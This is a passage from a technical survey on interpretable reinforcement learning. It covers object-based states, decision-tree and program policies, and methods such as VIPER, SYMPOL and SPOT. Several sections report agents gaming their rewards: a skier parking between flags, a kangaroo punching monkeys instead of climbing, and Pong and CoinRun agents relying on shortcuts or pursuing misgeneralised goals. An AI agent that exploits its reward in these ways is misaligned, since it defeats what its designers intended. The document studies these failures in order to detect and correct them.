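To stop the ward agent from discharging patients too early, a designer could use seven machine states that count consecutive stable checks from 0 to 6. An unstable reading returns the count to 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 for discharging a patient at a count of 6, after 24 stable hours, and no reward at any lower count. A nurse could read this diagram and confirm that the agent gets no reward for early discharge.

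The reward now depends on the pair $(s, u)$ rather than on pressure and lactate alone, so treating the pair as the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. A readable policy would need the count as an input. The designer supplies the events, the program that detects them and usually the diagram. However, Glanois and colleagues describe related work in which the agent learns a finite-state diagram itself and uses it to set subgoals.

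A readable reward can still encourage the wrong behavior. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) wanted an agent to ski between pairs of flags in the Atari game Skiing, so they added a reward based on its horizontal distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The designers had to watch the agent to discover that the reward encouraged this, even though the reward was easy to read. They then added a reward for speed. With both additions, the agent averaged −6,530 points, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human. Agents without the extra rewards did worse than random play.

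Some facts that matter never appear in the readings at all, and the agent then needs a belief state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, its probability for each hidden state $s'$ becomes

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

where $O$ is the probability of the observation in each hidden state, and the symbol $\propto$ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of internal bleeding, and that pressure stays low after fluids in 70% of bleeding patients and 20% of others. If the pressure stays low, the chance of bleeding rises to $0.14 / (0.14 + 0.16)$, or about 47%. A policy that calls a surgeon above 40% would be perfectly readable.

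To use this method, the designer must list the hidden states and supply both $P$ and $O$. Each yes-or-no hidden fact doubles the number of states, so ten facts give 1,024 states, each with its own probability. She could instead show the doctor one probability for each fact, but that would leave out which facts tend to occur together, and the best treatment may depend on that.

### Getting readable states from a screen

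Most research on extracting states from raw input uses Atari games. *OCAtari* (2023) adds lists of objects to the Arcade Learning Environment, the field's standard collection of these games. One of its methods finds objects in the screen image. The other produces the same kind of list from the game's 128 bytes of memory, which takes less computing. The memory method is nearly perfect, so researchers can study a policy without worrying about object-detection errors. However, it relies on someone having worked out what the relevant bytes mean, and a hospital has no equivalent memory to read for a patient.

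Delfosse and colleagues built their agents, called SCoBots, on these object lists. The name is short for Successive Concept Bottlenecks. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information must pass through on its way to the output, and a SCoBot has two of them:

$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t$$

The first step turns the frames $s_t$ into objects $\Omega_t$, with properties such as category, size, colour, and present and previous position. The second applies a fixed set of functions to the objects to produce relations $\Gamma_t$, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The last step uses these quantities to choose an action. For this step, Delfosse and colleagues train a small neural network and then distil it into a decision tree. A person supplies the functions, and an expert can delete objects, properties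 or relations that she considers irrelevant.

The relations improve the tree's performance as well as its readability. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while the neural versions did clearly worse on only one. A network can subtract one position from another internally, whereas each test in an ordinary tree compares a single quantity with a threshold. If the ball and the paddle can each be at 150 heights, a tree that tests only separate heights needs at least 150 end points to decide exactly whether the ball is above the paddle. If the difference between the heights is an input, the tree needs only one test. However, adding relations makes the state longer, since ten objects have 45 pairwise distances on each axis, and the number of features also affects how interpretable a policy appears when researchers measure it.

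Other researchers let an agent's skills determine its symbols. A skill, or option, is a smaller policy, such as walking to a door, with conditions for starting and stopping. To judge whether a plan will work, the agent mainly needs to know whether one skill tends to end where the next can begin. The methods that Glanois and colleagues describe therefore cluster the situations in which skills start and end, and treat each cluster as a symbol. One symbol might cover every situation in which "open the door" would succeed, whatever else is in the room. The designer no longer has to write the symbols, but the clusters have no names, so a person has to inspect examples from each cluster and guess what they have in common, much as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts.

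Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can name the features that matter for a task. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces iTRACE, a system that prompts such a model for these features using sample images and basic facts about the task. For Skiing, the model listed the positions of the next gate, the nearest tree and the skier, along with the skier's horizontal speed. A second model then writes code that computes these features from images that another program has segmented. Running this process at every step would slow training by a factor of about 20,000, so iTRACE trains a small network to imitate the code's output. A tree-based policy then learns to act on the features.

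iTRACE's researchers asked each model 50 times and kept the most common answer. Voting removes erratic answers but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. In Skiing, a simple driving task and a small grid world, the tree-based policy came close to an agent trained on pixels. The researchers did not test whether people understood the resulting policies, and relied partly on an earlier human study of similar trees.

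### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-known discovery made with a readable state came when Delfosse and colleagues trained a SCoBot to play Pong without expert guidance and read its decision tree. The agent largely ignored the ball and chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's.

This happened because the opponent is programmed to always follow the ball with a small delay, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 99.6% between the paddle's height and the ball's in 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more dependable signal.

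They tested the idea by hiding the opponent while it carried on playing. The scores of the SCoBot and of ordinary agents trained on pixels all fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so their play had seemed sensible. A missing paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, so this test alone would be weaker evidence about the pixel agents. But Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball.

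To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new SCoBots could play with or without a visible opponent, and their average score in the ordinary game did not fall (17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before). An extra reward for keeping the agent's paddle near the ball's height also produced agents that did not depend on the opponent. An engineer could paint out the opponent's paddle for a pixel agent too, but she would first need a reason to suspect it, such as the one the researchers found in the tree.

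Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong fault goal misalignment and compare it with a case from the platform game CoinRun. During training, the coin always stood at the end of the level. When di Langosco and colleagues moved it, their agents avoided the coin and headed for the end as before. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in training and keeps pursuing it competently when the two differ. Pong fits this description less well, because the agents there had a poor way of locating the ball and could hardly play without the opponent. In CoinRun the agents kept their skills and only the goal was wrong, which is more worrying in an agent that can do damage.

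A readable state could help in both games. A CoinRun tree that tested the distance to the end of the level, but nothing about the coin, would reveal the problem before anyone moved the coin. A readable state would help less in Kangaroo, where the agent learns exactly what the reward encourages. The mother kangaroo should climb to rescue her joey but earns more points by staying on the ground floor and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for approaching the joey, and the guided agents then completed the level every time.

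### Tests on altered games

Blüml and colleagues then tested whether such shortcuts are common. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 220 altered versions of Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. If an agent fails at an easier version, the failure can't be explained by the game's difficulty. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars have stopped. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts are gone.

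About 130 people recruited online each practised one original game and then played it and an altered version. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and noticeably lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents mostly did worse on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, which held up better than the other pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

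Object-based agents coped well with changed colours, since the list of objects stays much the same. The SCoBots' trees also lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. However, all the object-based agents did badly on most changes to gameplay. On a larger set of variations, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop (20%), but IMPALA still scored above human level on average. Readable states seem to remove some shortcuts, but they are clearly not the only source of robustness.

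Part of the weakness may come from how the state records positions. In Asterix, the player runs along platforms to collect objects such as cauldrons. A cauldron just to the right calls for the same move on every platform, but its screen coordinates differ each time, so the agent has to learn the move repeatedly. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every object. They compared the two descriptions on 13 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human scores 1:

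| Network that received the objects | Screen coordinates | Coordinates relative to the player |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |

An agent trained on pixels, which had to find the objects for itself, scored 0.69, and both object-based agents scored lower than that when they used screen coordinates. On altered games, the transformer lost 30% of its score with screen coordinates and only 4% with relative ones. A person would find either description easy to read, so readability does little to help a designer predict such a difference. The designer also has to choose the reference object for relative coordinates, and in table football Derstroff and colleagues used the ball instead of a player. Their policies are still neural networks, so only the inputs are readable.

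HackAtari changes games by overwriting their memory, which limits what researchers can alter. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 games from scratch, with built-in object lists and rules that anyone can edit, for example to move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty. In tests on 15 games, standard agents also performed worse under this wider range of changes. The object lists leave out internal values, such as the counters that determine when an enemy reappears. This is fair to the agent, since human players can't see the counters either, but even a perfect list of visible objects may not be a complete state.

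### Wrong concepts and overloaded ones

A policy that uses named features depends on the accuracy of the program that extracts them. In the SCoBots study, Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable extractor by making it miss 5% of objects and adding random errors to positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained without these errors on every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents used neural networks, and a decision tree may be more sensitive to such errors because it has sharp thresholds. One of the trees for Skiing steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. If the true distance is 16 pixels, and the extractor makes independent errors with the same standard deviation in the positions of the skier and the flag, the measured distance will be below 15 about 41% of the time,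 and the tree will take the other branch. Someone who checks the decision will find every step in the tree correct, because the error is in the distance it received as input.

Such mistakes are harder to detect when nobody knows the true state. iTRACE's small network usually agreed with the generated code on more than 95% of yes-or-no features, but this figure doesn't reflect mistakes in the code itself. When labelling example images from Skiing, the vision-language model sometimes confused the skier with decorations. The final code was still good enough to train a capable agent, so the process can tolerate some errors, but a good score doesn't prove that each feature means what its name suggests.

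A feature can also carry more information than its name implies. Suppose an engineer trains a network to score "the patient looks short of breath" from a bedside video, together with the policy, so that both adapt to the reward. The network could learn to output 0.81 for patients whom a drug will help and 0.83 for patients whom it will harm. A doctor would read both scores as "yes", but a policy with a threshold at 0.82 would treat the two groups differently, using information that the feature's name doesn't describe. Researchers who study concept bottlenecks call this leakage. Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent this form of leakage, but it would also discard real differences of degree.

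SCoBots reduce the risk because their extractor is separate from the policy and is not trained on the reward. Delfosse and colleagues also left out an optional connection through which Zabounidis and colleagues had passed additional, unnamed information to the part that chooses the action. Neither precaution would have prevented the Pong fault, because the opponent's height was accurate and correctly named but still served as a stand-in for the ball. Deleting a feature may not remove its information either. Derstroff and colleagues take the player's absolute position out of the state, but they point out that a network could work it out again from stationary objects, which can serve as landmarks.

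### Readable problems without compact solutions

Kohler and colleagues left open whether every readable MDP has a readable solution, but the answer is almost certainly no. The main evidence is a proof by Allender, Arora and colleagues in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002). It shows that some compactly described factored MDPs have no good policy that is also compact, if a widely believed assumption in complexity theory holds.

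Allender and colleagues showed that some factored MDPs have no short policy that is optimal. Researchers already knew that finding the best policy for a factored MDP can take an impractical amount of computing, but a policy that is hard to find could still be short. For example, it may be hard to colour the points of a map-like network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but a solution is easy to write down.

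They measure a policy's size by the size of the smallest circuit of simple logic gates that computes it. A family of circuits is compact if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables $n$, such as $n^3$. Trees and neural networks of moderate size convert into circuits of moderate size, so the measure covers nearly every form of policy in use. They assume that some problems a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time have no compact circuits.

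The proof turns a conversation between two characters, Arthur and Merlin, into an MDP. Arthur has limited computing time and a coin to flip, and he wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer is yes by replying to his random challenges. Complexity theorists had shown that every memory-limited problem has a conversation in which Merlin can convince Arthur if the answer is yes, but will almost certainly be caught if it is no.

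Allender and colleagues use the contents of Arthur's memory as the state, with one variable per bit. Each bit depends on only a few bits from the step before, so every variable has few parents. The agent plays Merlin. Its two actions are to send a 0 or a 1, and it earns a reward if Arthur accepts. If a compact circuit could compute a good policy, we could put it in Merlin's place, run the conversation several times and see whether Arthur ever accepts. This procedure would itself be a compact circuit for a problem assumed to have none, so under that assumption no compact circuit can compute a good policy.

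Accepting a worse policy doesn't help with these MDPs. For infinitely many problem sizes, no compact circuit earns even $1/100$, $1/n$ or $1/n^{10}$ of the best possible reward. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues extend the result to policies that fall short by an exponential factor. They also remark that the problem can be chosen so that every compact policy does badly from a substantial share of states.

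The result does not show that most readable MDPs are like this. The ward has a two-test solution, and Allender and colleagues built their examples to encode hard computations. The theorem also describes how policy size grows as problems get larger, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular ward with twenty variables has a short near-optimal policy. Nor is it a reason to prefer neural networks to trees, because where it applies, it rules out compact networks too.

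A policy can have a short description without being simulatable. A program that searches through possible futures and picks the best action may take only a page, and a person could read it and understand what it is for, but carrying it out by hand could take longer than a lifetime. Compactness is also a much weaker requirement than readability, because a compact circuit can easily have far too many gates for anyone to read.

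*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) proves a related result about Q-values. For a broad class of MDPs, circuits with a fixed number of layers can represent the transitions and rewards at moderate size, but they need exponential size to represent the best Q-values. A policy can be simpler than its Q-values because it only has to identify the best action, not how much each action is worth. A designer who can't find a short policy may also change the problem. Iterative bounding MDPs, for example, make the agent request information about the state before it acts, so that the solution takes the form of a tree.

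## Policies that a person can read and how they are learned

Even when a short, good policy exists, it can be hard to find. Training improves a neural network through many small adjustments to its weights, but a tree's decisions don't change gradually when its thresholds do. Moving the ward tree's threshold from 65 to 65.1 has no effect unless a patient's pressure lies between the two, and then it changes that patient's treatment completely. Researchers have dealt with this by building a tree that imitates a trained network, by training or searching for the tree directly, and by rewriting the decision problem so that its solution is a tree.

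### Trees and their alternatives

The ward's two-test tree is also a rule list, an ordered series of conditions in which the first true condition determines the action. Any tree can be written as a rule list if every test leads directly to an action on at least one side.

Logic rules can refer to objects through variables, as in "give fluids to any patient whose lactate is high and whose heart is sound". Such rules suit relational states, but someone has to define "high" first. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that trees have an advantage here because they can compare a reading with a threshold directly.

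A linear map multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, cite a policy for this task that Landajuela and colleagues found:

$$\pi(s) = 10\,s_3 + s_4$$

Here $s_3$ is the pole's angle, $s_4$ is its angular velocity, and the result is the push. If the pole leans 0.05 to the right while swinging back to the left at 0.3, the push is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, or gently to the right. An ordinary tree can only approximate this rule because each of its tests uses a single feature, so the slanted boundary between pushing left and pushing right becomes a staircase. Some researchers allow each test to combine several features, which makes the tree shorter but each test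 harder to read.

Programs can contain all of these forms and can also use earlier readings. In the earlier example, the patient's pressure recovers under the vasopressor and falls when the drug wears off. A program could break this cycle with the line "if the last treatment was a vasopressor and pressure is below 80, repeat it". A tree could do the same only if the designer added the last treatment to its inputs.

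### Copying a trained network

Distillation starts from a network that already acts well, called the teacher. An engineer could record the teacher's decisions and fit a tree to them, but the tree would then learn only from states that the teacher reaches, and its own actions may lead it to others. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), if a copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the teacher's states and the penalty per step is at most 1, the copy's total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and one error per thousand decisions, the excess can reach 10, although a copy that stayed in the teacher's states would average only 0.1 errors per run.

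Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which lets the copy act while it is still learning:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree act, and label each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add these states to the records, fit a new tree to all of them and go back to step 3.

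After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the tree that performs best in a final test. On a hospital ward, step 3 would require a simulator, because otherwise partly trained trees would determine real patients' treatment.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single tree on the states from all rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. $u$ is small if the teacher can recover within a few steps, but if one mistake ruins every later step, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

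DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, although some matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which follows the same loop but gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where the star marks the teacher's values. The weight is the amount that the worst action would lose. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the records, in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.

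One example has five equally likely states in a row, and the episode ends after one action in any of them. The decision tree may test the state's number only once.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's action | A | A | B | A | A | | |
| Cost of an error | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Best tree by plain imitation | A | A | A | A | A | 1 | 10 |
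| Best tree by weighted imitation | A | A | B | B | B | 2 | 2 |

Plain imitation minimizes the number of errors, so it picks "always A", which is wrong only in state 3, where an error loses 10. With weights, state 3 accounts for ten of every fourteen draws, and the best tree switches to B after state 2. This tree would be a worse surrogate, since it matches the teacher in three of the five states instead of four, but a better policy, since it loses only a fifth as much.

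VIPER's weight is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select video clips, and it has the same weaknesses. For the ward patient with high lactate, the weight is 0.21, even if the only mistake a tree would plausibly make is to wait, which loses 0.14. Bastani and colleagues prove a better guarantee for the weighted method than DAgger's, without the factor $u$. However, they acknowledge that the theory doesn't strictly cover decision trees, because no known procedure for fitting trees meets its conditions.

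The weights made the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, with a state made of positions and speeds, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and end points together) for a perfect score of 21, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't make the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

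### What VIPER proved about its trees

Bastani and colleagues used decision trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of them. For Atari Pong, they measured how far the inputs could shift before the tree's action changed, and found margins between 0.5 and 2.8 at five randomly chosen states. They could not prove that the tree would win because they had no model of how the game behaves.

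They could prove more about a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree applies a fixed action within each region of the state space. If the ball has some minimum vertical speed, whether it can ever get past the paddle therefore reduces to a finite set of linear inequalities. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such inequalities, can determine whether it can.

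The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in testing, but the solver found a way for it to lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top to override it. The solver then confirmed that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the fault. The original network didn't have this fault, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had others.

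Their CartPole proof is weaker. A tree with one test was enough for a perfect score, but the solver proved only that it would keep the pole up for the first ten steps of a 200-step run, using a simplified linear model of the physics. A perfect score also did not guarantee stability, which means settling at the target instead of just staying within bounds. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. The researchers got a stable tree by copying a classical engineering controller that was already guaranteed to be stable near the target.

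A solver can check trees that are too large for a person to read. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189. This tree can choose the robot's actions, but it isn't an interpretable policy by the definition used here because no person could read it.

### Searching for a program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for a policy written as a program instead of a tree. The designer first decides what counts as readable by writing a sketch, a grammar that lists the kinds of expression the program may contain. For a racing simulator, their sketch allowed if-then-else statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that correct an error based on its current size, its recent total and its rate of change.

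The search begins with a trained network. It generates programs that resemble the current one, tunes their numbers and keeps the program whose actions are closest to the network's on a set of recorded histories. The new program then drives, and the search adds to the set some of the situations it gets into, such as heading for a wall, with the actions the network would have taken there. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes this method as imitation learning through DAgger. Verma and colleagues use the network as a guide because the reward changes irregularly from one program to the next, and distance from the network is easier to reduce.

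The resulting program for the accelerator uses two of the 29 sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and to 0.40 otherwise. An engineer who knows PID controllers can read the whole rule in a minute, but would find it harder to explain why one coefficient is 48.79.

The programs drove less well than the networks, but Verma and colleagues report that they drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred more easily to new tracks. They attribute the smoothness to the sketch, which leaves little room for erratic steering. The sketch also contains much human knowledge about car control, so the result doesn't show that a search could find such a program in a field without a formula like PID. Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed the method even on cart-pole.

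### Pruning a copied tree

A copied tree usually contains more tests than it needs, and an engineer can try to remove some. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a paper still under revision, copied ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 end points, or leaves. These are some of the scores before pruning:

| Task | Tree | Network |
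|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| Walker2d (a simulated walking robot) | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |

The trees for CartPole and Swimmer scored as well as their teachers, or nearly so. The LunarLander tree scored higher than its teacher, and Ringer and Tokic suggest this was because the teacher had adapted too closely to its training. The trees for the walking and running robots scored only about half as high as their teachers, which Ringer and Tokic think was probably because the number of leaves was limited. VIPER's much larger HalfCheetah tree kept 96% of its teacher's score, which fits this explanation, though its teacher was also much weaker.

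Their pruning method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used and removes the least-used ones in batches. Rarely used nodes can be vital, as with the third state in the example above, so the method measures the reward after each removal. If the reward drops too far, it restores the batch and tries smaller ones. It also merges any test whose two leaves give the same action, which shortens the tree without changing any decision. In the last step for CartPole, this process reduced a tree from eight leaves to six while performance held steady.

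The results for a version of LunarLander with continuous controls were less orderly. The tree reached about 90% of its teacher's score with 1,024 leaves, 52% to 62% with around 120, and 78% with 32. Individual scores varied by about 90 points or more around these averages, so the higher score with 32 leaves may be partly due to chance. On most tasks, Ringer and Tokic found that checking the reward during pruning worked better than limiting the tree's depth.

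### When the best small tree is a bad copy

Copying a policy more faithfully doesn't always produce a better small tree. For example, an agent may have to choose between a short path and a safe one. The short path is worth 10 if the agent gets every choice in a long later series right and −10 if it gets any wrong. The safe path is always worth 6. Each right choice on the short path depends on whether an odd number of ten lights are on. Checking this takes a tree with 1,024 leaves, but the designer wants at most eight.

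The teacher takes the short path and earns 10. A small tree can copy the teacher's choice at the fork, but it will almost certainly get a later choice wrong and end up with −10. The best small tree takes the safe path instead and earns 6.

VIPER's weights don't solve this problem. At the fork, the teacher's Q-values are 10 for the short path and 6 for the safe one, but these are the returns if the teacher makes all the later choices. If the small tree makes them, the short path is worth about −10, which the teacher's Q-values don't reflect. Pruning doesn't help much either, because a pruned copy of the teacher starts on the short path and has no branch that leads to the safe one.

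*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this the imitation gap. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with a driving task called PotholeWorld, in which the agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit, while the other two contain potholes that each reduce the reward by 5. An agent that stays in the first lane gets a total reward of 45, and one that weaves perfectly between the potholes gets close to 50.

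When Topin and colleagues limited the depth of the trees, VIPER's shallow trees copied the weaving poorly and hit potholes. CUSTARD, their own method, which searches for the best tree within the limit, chose the first lane when the tree was too shallow to keep track of the potholes. Without a depth limit, VIPER averaged 46.3 and the three versions of CUSTARD between 45.4 and 49.2, so the difference between the methods mattered most when the tree had to be small. Topin and colleagues designed the task to produce this difference, so the result shows that it can occur but not that it is common.

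### Training the tree itself

To avoid the gap, researchers can judge each tree by its own return. One approach makes the tree soft enough for ordinary training. Suppose a patient has a lactate of 2.5 and the test is whether lactate exceeds 2. A soft test calculates

$$\sigma(2.5 - 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

and sends the patient 62% of the way down the "yes" branch and 38% down the "no" branch. A slight change to the threshold now slightly changes the output, so training can adjust it. But every patient passes through the whole tree at once, and a soft test usually mixes several features, so the tree is hard to read. Engineers therefore harden it after training, by keeping one feature per test and sending each patient down one branch only. The hardened tree is a different policy, and nobody has trained it.

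Marton and colleagues measured how much performance a soft tree loses when it is hardened. On CartPole, the soft tree scored the maximum of 500, and its hardened version scored 128. Their alternative, SYMPOL, acts with an ordinary hard tree throughout training. When the agent acts, SYMPOL rounds 0.62 to 1, and the patient goes entirely down the "yes" branch. When training adjusts the threshold, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve. That slope is mathematically wrong for a hard test, but it usually moves the threshold in a useful direction.

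SYMPOL trains its trees with PPO, a common algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. PPO also needs an estimate of each state's value, which SYMPOL gets from a neural network that the engineer can discard after training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that the approach works with any gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm. The main difficulty is keeping training stable, because a change to the test at the top of a tree can reroute most states at once. SYMPOL therefore gathers more experience between updates as training proceeds.

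Marton and colleagues compared average scores over 25 test runs per method:

| Policy | CartPole | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 241 | −191 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −124 | −310 |
| Soft tree, hardened | 128 | −221 | −1,343 |
| Tree copied from the network (depth up to 8) | 476 | −150 | −854 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −57 | −323 |

SYMPOL's trees beat the copied trees on all three of these tasks and were smaller, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292. On LunarLander, however, SYMPOL scored far below the network. Ringer and Tokic's copied tree scored 233 on that game with up to 1,024 leaves. The two studies used different teachers and settings, but together they suggest that SYMPOL's advantage is limited to small trees, and that LunarLander needs either a bigger tree or better features. Marton and colleagues concede that trees may not be ideal where physical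 relationships matter, and recommend them more for states described by categories.

They also give an example of how reading the policy helps an engineer. In a small grid world called DistShift, the agent has to cross a room to a goal without stepping into lava. SYMPOL learned a tree that solved the task without testing for the goal. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which amounted to following the wall, and avoided the lava. This was enough because the goal was always in the same corner during training. Marton and colleagues predicted from the tree that the agent would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and it did. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree tested for the goal and solved the altered rooms.

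### Searching for the best tree

For a small enough problem, a computer can look for the best tree of a given size. It needs the MDP's transition probabilities and rewards, and a finite list of states. The method called OMDT, from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem in terms of $\varphi(s,a)$, the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$. The goal is to maximise

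$$\sum_{s,a} \varphi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

while the visits balance, so that for every state $s'$

$$\sum_a \varphi(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)$$

where $p_0(s')$ is the chance of starting in $s'$. In other words, the agent can be in a state only if it started there or came from another state. Without further conditions, computers can solve this quickly. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables for the tree, such as which feature a test uses and which leaf each state ends in, and requires every state's action to match its leaf. These variables make the problem hard. A solver splits the possibilities into groups and discards any group whose best conceivable score is below that of a tree it has already found. According to Xiong and colleagues, OMDT can handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, but it needed hours to beat VIPER on noughts and crosses.

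Their own method, SPOT, works in rounds. Each round calculates the value of every state under the current tree, holds those values fixed and searches for the tree whose choice of a single action in each state would improve on them most. With the values fixed, the states are linked only by having to share one tree, so SPOT has to split only the possible trees into groups, not the possibilities for each state. It gets a quick upper limit on a group's score by letting each state use the tree in the group that scores best for that state.

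Unlike VIPER, SPOT uses the tree's own values. At the fork in the earlier example, a tree that fails on the short path gets a value of −10 for it, which favors the safe path in the next round. However, Xiong and colleagues' guarantee that SPOT reaches the best result applies only if some tree of the permitted size is an optimal policy for the whole MDP, and no such tree exists in the fork example. Otherwise, each round finds the best tree for the current values, which may not be the best tree overall.

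Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, allowing an hour for each and three levels of tests. SPOT did better on five and worse on four. They also ran a version of SPOT that starts from a tree OMDT finds in five minutes. This version did better than OMDT on five problems, the same on one and worse on three, although they write that it "consistently outperforms" the others. Its normalised score was 0.64 against OMDT's 0.05 on one communications problem, but 0.65 against 0.81 on a game in which a tiger chases an antelope.

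People can misread even a small tree. SPOT's tree for the tiger game covers 625 states with eight leaves, and its inputs are the coordinates of the tiger and the antelope. Xiong and colleagues say that in open areas the tiger moves up when it is below its prey, but the test they report is only whether the tiger's vertical position is 0.4 or less, so the tiger moves up from there even if the antelope is below it. A reader can catch this mistake by comparing the tree with the description, and catching it would be much harder with a network.

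### Making questions into actions

Topin and colleagues' method changes the problem instead of the learning algorithm. Using a decision tree means asking a few questions about the state and then acting. An iterative bounding MDP makes those questions actions the agent can choose, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn which questions to ask and when.

The designer starts with a base MDP, the original problem, whose features she scales to lie between 0 and 1. The new state contains the original one plus a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $h$ for each feature, which begin at 0 and 1. The agent can take any of the original actions or make a query, which names a feature and a fraction $v$. The query compares the feature with the threshold

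$$l + v\,(h - l)$$

If the feature is at or below the threshold, the threshold becomes the feature's new upper bound. Otherwise, it becomes the new lower bound. The agent receives a small fixed penalty for each query, and the underlying state doesn't change. When the agent takes an original action, the original problem moves to its next state, and all lower bounds reset to 0 and all upper bounds to 1.

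Suppose that the features are $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.8$, and that a query costs 0.1:

| Step | Comparison | Bounds on $x$ | Bounds on $y$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | |
| Query $x$ at ½ | 0.3 is below 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.1 |
| Query $y$ at ½ | 0.8 is above 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 |
| Original action | | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | from the original problem |

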